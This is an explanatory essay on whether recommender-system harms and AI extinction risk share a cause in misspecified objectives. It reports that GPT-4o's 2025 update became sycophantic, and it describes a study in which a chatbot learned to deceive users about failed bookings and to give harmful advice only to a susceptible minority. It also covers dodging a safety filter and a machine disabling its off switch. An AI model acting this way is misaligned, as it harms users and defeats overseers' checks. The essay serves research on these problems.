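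*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this fault from ordinary incompetence. A robot that crashes into walls in a new building will improve if its engineers give it a better model of how the world works. A robot with the wrong goal may become more dangerous with a better model, because it can plan more competently towards that goal. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, would competently answer questions its developers didn't intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The paper mentions a conjecture that the model had learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. This remains a conjecture, which shows how hard it is to tell a bad reward from a badly learned goal by watching what a system does.

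*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still connects to step 1, because it cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell when it warns that a capable system with the wrong goal could bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their theorem is about the quantity a system pursues, whether a company wrote it down or the system picked it up in training. Russell could therefore be right that the two dangers end in the same way, with a capable system pursuing something that leaves out what people care about. But his claim of a common root is about how the dangers begin, and they could begin differently.

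### Chatbots trained to please

Chatbots fall between the two cases. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing, then train it further with a reward, which is an objective they supply, as they do for a recommender. If the reward depends on whether users like the answers, the model will probably become sycophantic.

A real example is the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

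In checking the update, OpenAI made a mistake similar to that of Kleinberg and colleagues' party host. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, and it released the update based on the users' reactions.

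This is good evidence for step 1, since the measure improved while the product got worse, but it isn't evidence for step 2. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Russell's recommender manipulates people because its training rewards long-term effects, whereas OpenAI blamed training that gave them too little weight. The model also didn't stop OpenAI from correcting it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on the Sunday, began the withdrawal on the Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

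Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested how bad such training could get in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and gave it conversations with simulated users. The conversations had 128,000 different opening situations across 28 scenarios, such as gambling, smoking and flight booking.

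Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
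| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drinking or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

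The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the training on other models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Not everyone who seeks help with a drinking problem will reward a chatbot for recommending a drink, so for the therapy setting the researchers made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when gameable users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details. It gave them harmful replies and behaved properly with everyone else.

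The incentive to give harmful advice only to gameable users is small but real. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 8 and harmful advice 2, while gameable users rate good advice 3 and harmful advice 9. If 2 in every 100 users are gameable, giving everyone good advice earns an average rating of 7.90, and giving everyone harmful advice earns 2.14. Giving good advice to the 98 ordinary users and harmful advice to the 2 gameable ones earns 8.02, the highest possible average. A check of randomly sampled conversations would find nothing wrong with about 98 per cent of them.

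Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect a problem in the trained chatbots. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from those before training. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, though not everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. The filter had blocked one way to get a high rating, and training led the chatbot to another. Shah's distinction applies here too, because this looks like an attempt to evade control but doesn't require the chatbot to have foreseen anything.

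As in the recommender simulations, the researchers decided what the users would reward. The booking tool always failed, and people who took a harmful risk had a good time. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that this matters less because of the 2 per cent result, since a small minority of such users would be enough. That is a reasonable warning about what could happen, but it provides no estimate of how often it does happen in real products.

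The results also don't establish step 2. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried looking as many as ten turns ahead, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what people value. The chatbot exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had.

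However, the chatbot learned something beyond its instructions. Its harmful behaviour carried over between scenarios and often from one setting to another, so training had taught it something broader than a set of replies. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so these justifications don't reveal the chatbot's goal. Nobody knows exactly what the chatbot learned from the reward, even though the reward was a misspecified objective that anyone could read.

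### A catastrophe without a powerful machine

In his Senate statements, Russell also describes how disaster could happen without any plan or takeover. He says that if hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every day, a slight bias in the chatbots could gradually make those people more hostile to China and so make nuclear war more likely. Here an everyday harm would help cause the catastrophe, rather than only resembling one as in step 4.

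Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the simulation of user tampering, develops this kind of link into a general theory. An existential catastrophe causes human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. People who discuss AI usually assume what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive version, in which a superintelligent machine causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken societies until a shock they could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

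The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI assistants embedded in recommender systems constantly put personalised pressure on people's opinions. Fake material has made it hard to know what to believe, governments carry out mass surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust their institutions or each other can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

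Suppose a society can recover from any shock up to a size of 100, and that each of five harms, one of them caused by recommenders, reduces the remaining limit by 15 per cent. One harm leaves the limit at 85, which seems tolerable. All five reduce it to about 44, so a shock of 50 is fatal. With only four, the limit would be about 52 and the society would survive. On these figures, making recommenders safe could prevent a catastrophe that they could not have caused by themselves.

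The example assumes that the damage adds up faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects the overall trend to be downwards, and gives no probability for any of this. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that shocks can spread fast, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, and an existential catastrophe is by definition one from which people don't recover.

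Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to find the points where societies become fragile. Until someone builds these tools, the theory describes how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is.

The accumulative version also depends more heavily on the evidence about social media than Russell's own step 4 does. Recommenders contribute to the scenario only as much as they weaken trust and cooperation, and the trials on Facebook, Instagram and X found small, mixed or no effects over a few weeks. Not all the harms in the scenario start with a misspecified objective, since an AI that a government uses to watch its citizens may be pursuing exactly the objective the government intended.

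## Which harms does the argument fit, and whose objective is at fault?

Some writers object that social media companies want engagement and have given their recommenders exactly that objective. On this view, the conflict is between the companies and the public, and calling the recommenders "misaligned AI" shifts the blame from people to their software.

### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment that help state this objection. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or company that creates and controls it, whatever it does to anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. A system can have direct alignment without social alignment if it imposes externalities, meaning effects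 on people outside a transaction.

In Korinek and Balwit's first example, Ted builds software to screen job applicants. He wants to avoid racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The software makes biased decisions anyway, because it picks up names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because the software fails by Ted's own standards. In the second example, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it has sharply increased political polarisation, and carries on. The recommender achieved its assigned goal, so they call this a failure of social alignment.

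Their third example, which they discuss under direct alignment, has the same recommender with the same objective, but this time Mark is dismayed by what he finds. The two cases differ in what Mark cares about, and the software could be identical in both.

Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter*, a commentary that Korinek co-wrote while Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter in 2022, applies the distinction to a real company. According to the commentary, Twitter's recommender "seems to be in direct alignment" because it is very good at keeping people on the platform, which brings in advertising revenue, but it also pollutes public discussion. Newspapers depended on advertising too, but their journalists and editors worked under professional norms about accuracy and public importance. Recommender systems took over the editors' job without those norms. The commentary treats it as established that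 social media causes polarisation, which the trials on Facebook, Instagram and X do not justify. Its distinction would still apply to any other harm that a company profits from.

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) defines alignment as agreement with the values of a principal, meaning whoever a system acts for. It says recommendations should serve the goals of users, designers and society. With three principals, calling a feed misaligned isn't very informative unless the speaker says which principal it is misaligned with. *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety* asks whether alignment was only about making AI obey "its corporate controllers".

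The objection also exposes a weakness in Russell's favourite story, that of King Midas, who went hungry because of his own wish. A company chooses the objective for its feed, but the harm falls mostly on other people, so the company has less reason than Midas to regret its choice.

### Is the company the runaway machine?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the charge about blame two years before *Human Compatible* appeared, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an article on capitalism and the technology industry's fear of superintelligent AI. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang*, he finds it ironic that people propose to align future machines' goals with human goals when society did nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. He suspects they prefer the question of friendly AI because it is "more fun to think about" than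 regulating an industry. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he later said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

Other writers also blame business incentives. Mazzucato and Strauss (2024) write that large technology companies maximise shareholder value by maximising engagement. In testimony to Canadian MPs recorded by openparliament.ca, the technology critic Tristan Harris said that YouTube didn't need its sidebar of recommended videos, and added it only because a business model of maximising engagement required it. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, many people called it one of the first big alignment problems in a released product. A writer on jasmi.news was surprised that people hadn't expected it, because OpenAI is a product company as well as a research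 lab, and product companies release changes that raise metrics such as thumbs-up ratings.

Russell's wording sometimes invites the complaint that he blames algorithms rather than the people behind them. He told the World Economic Forum that algorithms were having a massive effect on billions of people and that "we've given them a free pass for far too long". This wording treats the algorithms, rather than the companies that run them, as what should be held accountable. He was clearer about people's role when he complained to Lex Fridman about the lack of oversight and mentioned "the undergrads with too much caffeine" who wrote such algorithms.

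The objection goes too far if it means that the company's aim explains everything, because a company that wants more sales doesn't necessarily want every method of getting them. In Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan imagines someone telling a machine to sell more IVF services. The machine might learn to encourage people to delay having children, because some of them would then need IVF. Rahwan says that only a very villainous human would think of this, and that the people who built the machine wouldn't know. Greed alone wouldn't explain what happened, because the clinic wanted the sales but nobody there chose the method.

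The harm does not require a profit motive either. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform that aims only to make its users happy, and engagement data still mislead it. A company's feed may also serve the company itself badly. Mazzucato and Strauss write that short-term profits often override longer-term business objectives. If X's former head of product is right that changing how replies were treated sharply reduced "ragebait", the old setting was probably a mistake by the company's own standards too.

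Some recommender harms are failures of direct alignment, which the owner would like to fix. Others make money for the owner, who would rather leave them alone. Russell's argument easily covers the first kind, but explaining the second requires an account of the company's objective.

### Russell's reply about corporations

According to a short summary, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, Russell mentioned in the first lecture that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms". He thought it silly to blame corporations, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and said we should change them.

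Russell had discussed the same comparison with Lex Fridman about three years earlier. He said then that corporations happen to use people as components but are in effect machines that optimise quarterly profit, which is not aligned with humanity's well-being. He also called them primarily responsible for the world's inability to tackle climate change. That is hard to reconcile with calling it silly to blame them, although the summary of the lecture may have lost some nuance.

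To reply that a corporation is a machine with an incomplete objective is to concede that the feed has the wrong objective because the company does, and that the company has the wrong objective because the law lets it keep the profits without paying for the harm. Russell can then apply the standard model twice, once to the software and once to the company. This also makes the Midas story fit, because the public made the wish, by setting up companies to seek profit, and suffers from it.

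*Why Do Social Media Platforms Put Profits Before People?* (2023) blames two doctrines of Delaware corporate law. It argues that shareholder primacy obliges the directors of a social media company to maximise engagement and push the harms onto other people as long as nothing makes the company bear the cost. The second doctrine, on what directors may delegate, is said to prevent platforms from effectively committing themselves to act differently. If this is right, appointing a kinder chief executive would not change much.

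Suppose a company can run either of two feeds. The mild one earns it $10 million and does $2 million of harm to other people. The aggressive one earns $12 million and does $8 million of harm. The company will choose the aggressive feed, although the mild one is better by $4 million once the harm is counted. If the company had to pay for more than a third of the harm, the mild feed would be more profitable. In either case the recommender does its job and has no technical fault for an engineer to find.

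The reply works as a defence of Russell's theory, because Russell can agree with Chiang that companies pursue the wrong goals and add that this is one more misspecified objective. It works less well on responsibility, because companies that help write their own rules can't pass all the blame to the public. *TASRA*, a paper Russell co-wrote (Critch and Russell, 2023), points out that people built the fossil fuel industry but now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies have interfered in regulation. The paper mentions similar behaviour by tobacco companies and warns that an AI industry could do the same, only faster.

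Companies also contain people, who can read a report about harm, worry about it and object. A system trained on click histories cannot learn that a teenager is depressed unless someone adds that information to its data or objective. Treating the company as one more algorithm leaves out the people who could have acted differently. Chiang wanted to shift the blame from the software to the company, but Russell, in his reply, shifts it past the company to everybody.

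Chiang's comparison of corporations to runaway AI doesn't make future machines any safer. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) argues that corporations may resemble runaway AI without showing that runaway AI is impossible, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars doesn't mean there will never be fusion power. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) asks why AI couldn't cause destruction without intending it if companies can. Someone could therefore agree with Chiang about Facebook and with Russell about extinction. But they would have to read the social media example mainly as evidence that governments fail to control powerful companies, and less as evidence that engineers have trouble writing down objectives.

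### Sorting risks by who is responsible

In June 2023, the month before his Senate testimony, Russell wrote *TASRA* with Andrew Critch, who also worked at CHAI. *TASRA* sorts large-scale harms from AI into six types using a short series of questions. Is one group mainly accountable for the technology? Did that group expect it to have a major impact on society? Did they expect a substantial risk? Did they intend harm, and if so, were they acting for a state?

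| Type | Who is responsible | Example in *TASRA* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Trading algorithms from many companies interact and cause the 2010 "flash crash" |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A group that expected little impact | An advice chatbot goes viral, and groups of friends leave their jobs together |
| 3. Worse than expected | A group that expected a large impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant wins approval by making its users anxious |
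| 4. Wilful indifference | A group that foresaw harm and allowed it for profit or influence | A company gains users by getting them to cause problems for each other |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intended harm | Someone adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
| 6. State weaponisation | A state using AI in war, civil war or law enforcement | Armed drones carry out mass killings |

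The recommender that Russell usually describes belongs in Type 3. *TASRA* illustrates this type with an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains each one to the user. The assistant learns from positive feedback, which it gets whenever the user sends its draft. Users send more drafts when it makes the situation seem tricky, for instance by warning that a friend may take offence. Over several years, many users become anxious and distrustful. The company never intended this, and wishes it had asked people how they felt about their email as well as measuring how much they used the product. Critch and Russell cite *Human Compatible* here for the claim that reinforcement learning systems can learn to manipulate people.

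In the Type 4 story, a firm called X-corp runs automated tests on its product. The tests show that the product gains users when existing users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. An outside auditor can't make sense of the testing system and finds no fault, so the company keeps the strategy.

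In both stories, the software harms people because doing so raises its score. The stories differ in what the people in charge know, so a feed can move from Type 3 to Type 4 without a change to its code if someone in charge learns of the harm and leaves the feed alone. The Brookings commentary cites the Facebook Files, which Frances Haugen released, as documentation of polarisation, misinformation and toxic content reaching minors. To the extent that Facebook's managers knew about these harms and tolerated them, its feed belongs in Type 4. Critch and Russell say that the main challenge with Type 4 is not technological, and that society needs to keep examining companies that deploy such algorithms, as it does food and drug companies.

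Some of the harms people blame on recommenders belong in neither type. In one explanation of polarisation, Russell says the clickbait and disinformation industries have hijacked the feeds. If many publishers and several platforms each contribute a little to the harm, it is Type 1. A foreign government's propaganda campaign looks more like Type 6.

*TASRA* also qualifies the shared-root claim. Critch and Russell write that a single misaligned system is only one source of large-scale risk, and that "extinction risk is no exception". They say racism, misinformation and election interference can all arise from several systems interacting, or from people misusing otherwise aligned systems.

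The only story in the paper that may end in human extinction is a Type 1 story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, then automate almost everything else, and those that insist on keeping human workers can't compete. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they can run without any human input. The firms' objectives are a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. By the time people agree that the companies are doing harm, they depend on those companies for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen start to run out.

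This is Russell's comparison between corporations and algorithms, with the human components removed. The objectives are still wrong, so recommender harms and extinction risk still partly share a cause. But a company that corrected its own objective would probably lose business to its rivals, so fixing the objectives one system at a time would not be enough. Of the two arguments linking social media to extinction, this one treats the company's pursuit of profit as the common cause, and it explains the Type 4 cases better than an account based on badly specified software does.

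*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that *TASRA* does not explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of all humans. This is a fair description, since a crime by one gang and a plot to kill everyone fall under the same one of *TASRA*'s six types. The types are more useful for identifying whom to hold responsible than for showing how severe the harm could be.

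### Harms that fit, and harms that don't

The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined in *Science* fits step 1 better than social media does. It used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care, and so underserved Black patients. When one group receives less care than another for the same illness, less money is spent on its members, so a system that ranks people by cost will rate them as healthier.

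Suppose two patients are equally ill. One receives $10,000 of treatment a year, while the other has more trouble getting to a doctor and receives $6,000. A programme that offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 will accept only the first. More accurate predictions won't change this, because the second patient will cost less.

Korinek and Balwit divide alignment into three tasks: working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. If a hospital wants to help its sickest patients, the mistake here is in the second task. This explanation doesn't require the system to have changed patients' wishes or planned anything, and the hospital has its own reasons to correct the proxy. But if the buyer's real aim were to cut its costs, the algorithm would serve that aim quite well, and the case would start to resemble Mark's.

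Ted's hiring software is a similar case, but other kinds of discrimination fit less well. In another story from *TASRA*, employers screen applicants with an algorithm that predicts whether each person is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of the unemployed, and the algorithm then rates the same people as even more likely to be arrested. This has something in common with step 2, since the predictions help cause the arrests they forecast. But nobody trained the algorithm to cause arrests. The harm comes from many employers and police officers acting on the same predictions.

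Surveillance fits the argument poorly. A face-recognition system that helps a government find protesters is doing what the government wants, and a more accurate objective would help it find more of them. The question is whether the government should have such a system at all.

Deliberate misuse fits poorly for the same reason. Critch and Russell discuss a tool that accurately describes any picture, but whose makers don't want the public using it to target or study individuals. Their suggested safeguard is a second program that checks whether a picture is acceptable, for example because it contains no people, before the first one describes it. They would then scramble the combined code so that a hacker couldn't easily remove the check, although they admit that the rigorous methods for this are still too inefficient to be practical. These safeguards don't change the descriptive tool's objective,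 which had nothing wrong with it. Russell also treated misuse as a separate problem when he told Lex Fridman that even perfectly controllable AI would leave the problem of "Dr. Evil", who would ignore the safe designs. He called that partly a matter for policing and partly one for the profession's culture.

The working conditions of people who label training data or moderate posts lie further outside the framing. Low pay and distressing material can harm these workers before anyone switches a system on, whatever its objective. Efforts to correct a feed can add to this harm, because someone has to view the material that is kept from users. According to the Brookings commentary, social media companies have hired tens of thousands of moderators to tag, remove or block violent, sexually explicit and offensive content.

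### How courts assigned fault in 2026

So far, American juries have held companies responsible for harm to young users. In March 2026, in the first such case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had put profit ahead of its users' safety and harmed children's mental health, and the penalty was $375 million (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*).

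Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent about a harm it should have expected but didn't. A finding of negligence therefore doesn't by itself settle whether a case belongs in Type 3 or Type 4. The Los Angeles jury seems to have gone further. As summarised in Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury concluded that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. That conclusion, like the New Mexico finding, is close to what Critch and Russell mean by wilful indifference.

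These verdicts are weaker evidence for Russell's account of the mechanism. Plaintiffs in the Los Angeles litigation complain of features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, which gives a feed no end. People at the companies chose those features, which can keep users watching without learning anything about them. The features resemble the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model more than the recommender in step 2. The cases also don't test the claim about polarisation, because the injuries are depression, anxiety and disordered eating.

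Meta appealed in July, and so did YouTube, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. Since the March verdict they have mostly avoided further trials. The next two teenagers' cases ended in settlement or withdrawal, and all the companies involved settled a school district's test case, as Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen’s social media addiction lawsuit* reports.

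The largest agreement came on 26 August, when Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. The Korea Times values the settlements at up to $18 billion, while Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the figure at $17.1 billion. Morris says that Meta will pay over ten years and will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements. Florida rejected the deal as insufficient. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion, and Meta says it will appeal. That case was about misleading Facebook users over data privacy and hate speech, which no change to a recommender's objective would have prevented.

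The second Los Angeles trial was due to hear the claims of two teenagers against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Meta settled with one shortly before the trial and with the other on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, leaving Snap as the only defendant expected to face the jury. Morris, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that Meta paid two teenagers $7 million in total and that about 9,800 personal injury cases are still pending against the four largest social media companies. About 2,000 of those cases come from school districts.

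## Would the same remedy work for both problems?

If recommender harms and extinction risk share a cause, one remedy might work for both. Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he repeats three principles from *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

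### A machine that is unsure what people want

Berkeley researchers, including Russell, had already put this idea into mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the machine has only a probability for each possibility and has to narrow these down by watching the person and trying to help.

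*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person and a robot preparing a meal when only the person knows the recipe. The dish could be soup or salad, and both need tomatoes. A cook making soup alone might chop the tomatoes first. With a robot watching, the cook would do better to get out the stock pot first, so the robot can infer which dish to help with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not the best strategy in such games, and that in good play the person teaches and the machine actively learns.

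Under this remedy, a recommender would treat a click as evidence of what the user wants, rather than as the thing to maximise. Suppose someone has started watching videos of street fights. The recommender estimates a 60 per cent chance that the user is glad of them, in which case showing more is worth 5 to the user, and a 40 per cent chance that the user regrets them, in which case showing more is worth −10. Showing more is then worth −1 on average, and showing none is worth 0. Asking first causes annoyance worth −0.5, but it lets the recommender show the videos only to someone who wants them, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. A recommender that maximises clicks has no reason to ask, since the user will click either way.

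With the same numbers, an uncertain machine might accept an off switch, because leaving the switch alone raises the plan's expected value from −1 to 3 if a person will stop the plan whenever it is bad. The machine in the earlier off-switch example gained by disabling its switch because it had no doubt about its goal.

This protection weakens as the machine becomes more confident that its plan is good. At 99 per cent certainty, the switch adds only 0.1 to the machine's expected value. If people would mistakenly stop a good plan more than about 2 per cent of the time, that expected value would be higher without the switch. A feed that is wrongly certain about its users stops asking them questions, but its owner can still retrain it. A more capable machine that is wrongly certain might prevent the retraining.

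Assistance games are also very hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own problem has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that, despite much faster methods, working out the best strategy while the machine is running remains intractable. The paper looks for simpler strategies that keep the cooperative structure.

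A feed also has to serve more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-wrote, extends the model to a machine that serves many people with different wishes. Long-standing results in voting theory show that no way of combining preferences meets every reasonable condition, and these results apply here too. People may also mislead the machine to get their way. Someone who wants more jazz on a shared playlist could pretend to hate everything else, but to prove it they would have to listen only to jazz and give up other music they like. The paper studies how far such sacrifices discourage people from pretending.

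Assistance games also do not specify whose preferences the machine should learn. A perfectly built assistant that serves the company running a recommender will learn that the company wants advertising revenue, so the conflict between the company and the public remains.

### When the machine can change the answer

The standard assistance game assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed from the start. A machine that relies on this assumption could misread anyone whose tastes change. If its own recommendations gave a user a taste for conspiracy theories, it might infer from the later clicks that the user had wanted such content all along.

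*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, examines this problem for AI systems in general. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob currently doesn't want to see them, even if he later comes to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would then want to keep seeing them, even if he later stopped believing.

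Suppose the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 and turns him into a believer, after which each further exposure scores 100. The total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three, so a system that looks three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with that of recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which add up users' clicks even as the users' preferences change.

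They consider seven other objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | The system gains by converting him |
| Bob's at the end | Any change that leaves him satisfied counts as a success |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| That of the Bob who would have existed without the system | The system can't help him improve on that Bob, and may still influence him badly |
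| Bob's at each moment, with a ban on changing his tastes | The system may have almost nothing it can do |
| Bob's now, ignoring all later effects | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| That of one Bob whom the designers consider right | The designers have to choose him, and the system may still push Bob away from him |
| Every possible Bob's, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only choice |

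Judging by the end is close to how developers commonly train chatbots, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Judging by the start can also go wrong, though it sounds safer. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy.

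Clickbait also complicates the advice to keep a recommender's horizon short. A headline that disappoints people gets clicks now but reduces their trust later, so a system has an incentive to avoid clickbait only if its objective includes those later effects. Carroll and colleagues say that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove clickbait but create an incentive for another harm.

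The mathematics alone can't settle whether a system should change someone. Piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves could have exactly the same scores as the conspiracy theories, yet many parents would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either make the system so cautious that it does little, or make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. The researchers are cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

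One suggestion is to let users judge which changes to their preferences are welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender must learn which preferences people want to have. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and so would benefit from a feed that changed that taste. They object to the 2022 simulation by Carroll, Russell and others, which penalised departures from the tastes users would have developed with a random feed, because the penalty would also apply to welcome changes.

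Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should warn people before showing something likely to change them, much as film classification does. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who doesn't care for 1970s musicals could correct it. But an accurate warning requires predicting how an item will change a particular person, and no recommender has been shown to be capable of that.

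They also concede that a recommender could change people's wishes about their own preferences, then use those new wishes as permission for everything else. They argue that such wishes are more stable than ordinary tastes, which gives users some protection from a feed. That protection would be much weaker against a machine that could argue, learn what persuaded each person and keep trying for years. Asking for consent is a remedy for both problems, but it is least reliable with the kind of machine that worries Russell most.

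### Changing real feeds

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at CHAI, has led work on the more practical question of what a feed should maximise if not engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) has contributors from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify, the BBC and advocacy groups. Stray and his colleagues argue that a list of harms is not enough to build a recommender from. For example, a news recommender that avoids every false story still needs a rule for choosing among the true ones.

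The synthesis is more optimistic than Russell about reinforcement learning. It mentions his concern that such systems may learn to make users predictable, but says the same method could plan a good sequence of lessons or balance a user's news over weeks instead of one screen at a time. It describes the method as a promising way to serve people's well-being if designers can find suitable measures, which raises the problem in step 1 again.

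They also explain why asking users what they want may not improve a feed much. Most people don't use the controls platforms offer. Many don't know the controls exist or can't tell what they do, and in one experiment people were more satisfied with a system whose controls had random effects. The proposed alternative is buttons that people would want to press anyway, such as LinkedIn's "Insightful" reaction, which both sends a message to the writer and gives the recommender information about value.

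Stray's team then tested alternatives on real feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report an experiment with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. Researchers submitted ideas for new ranking algorithms, judges assessed them, and the team chose three. It added two of its own, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded. A browser extension applied the algorithms to people's feeds on desktop computers:

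- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which people on the left or right took a position usually associated with the other side.
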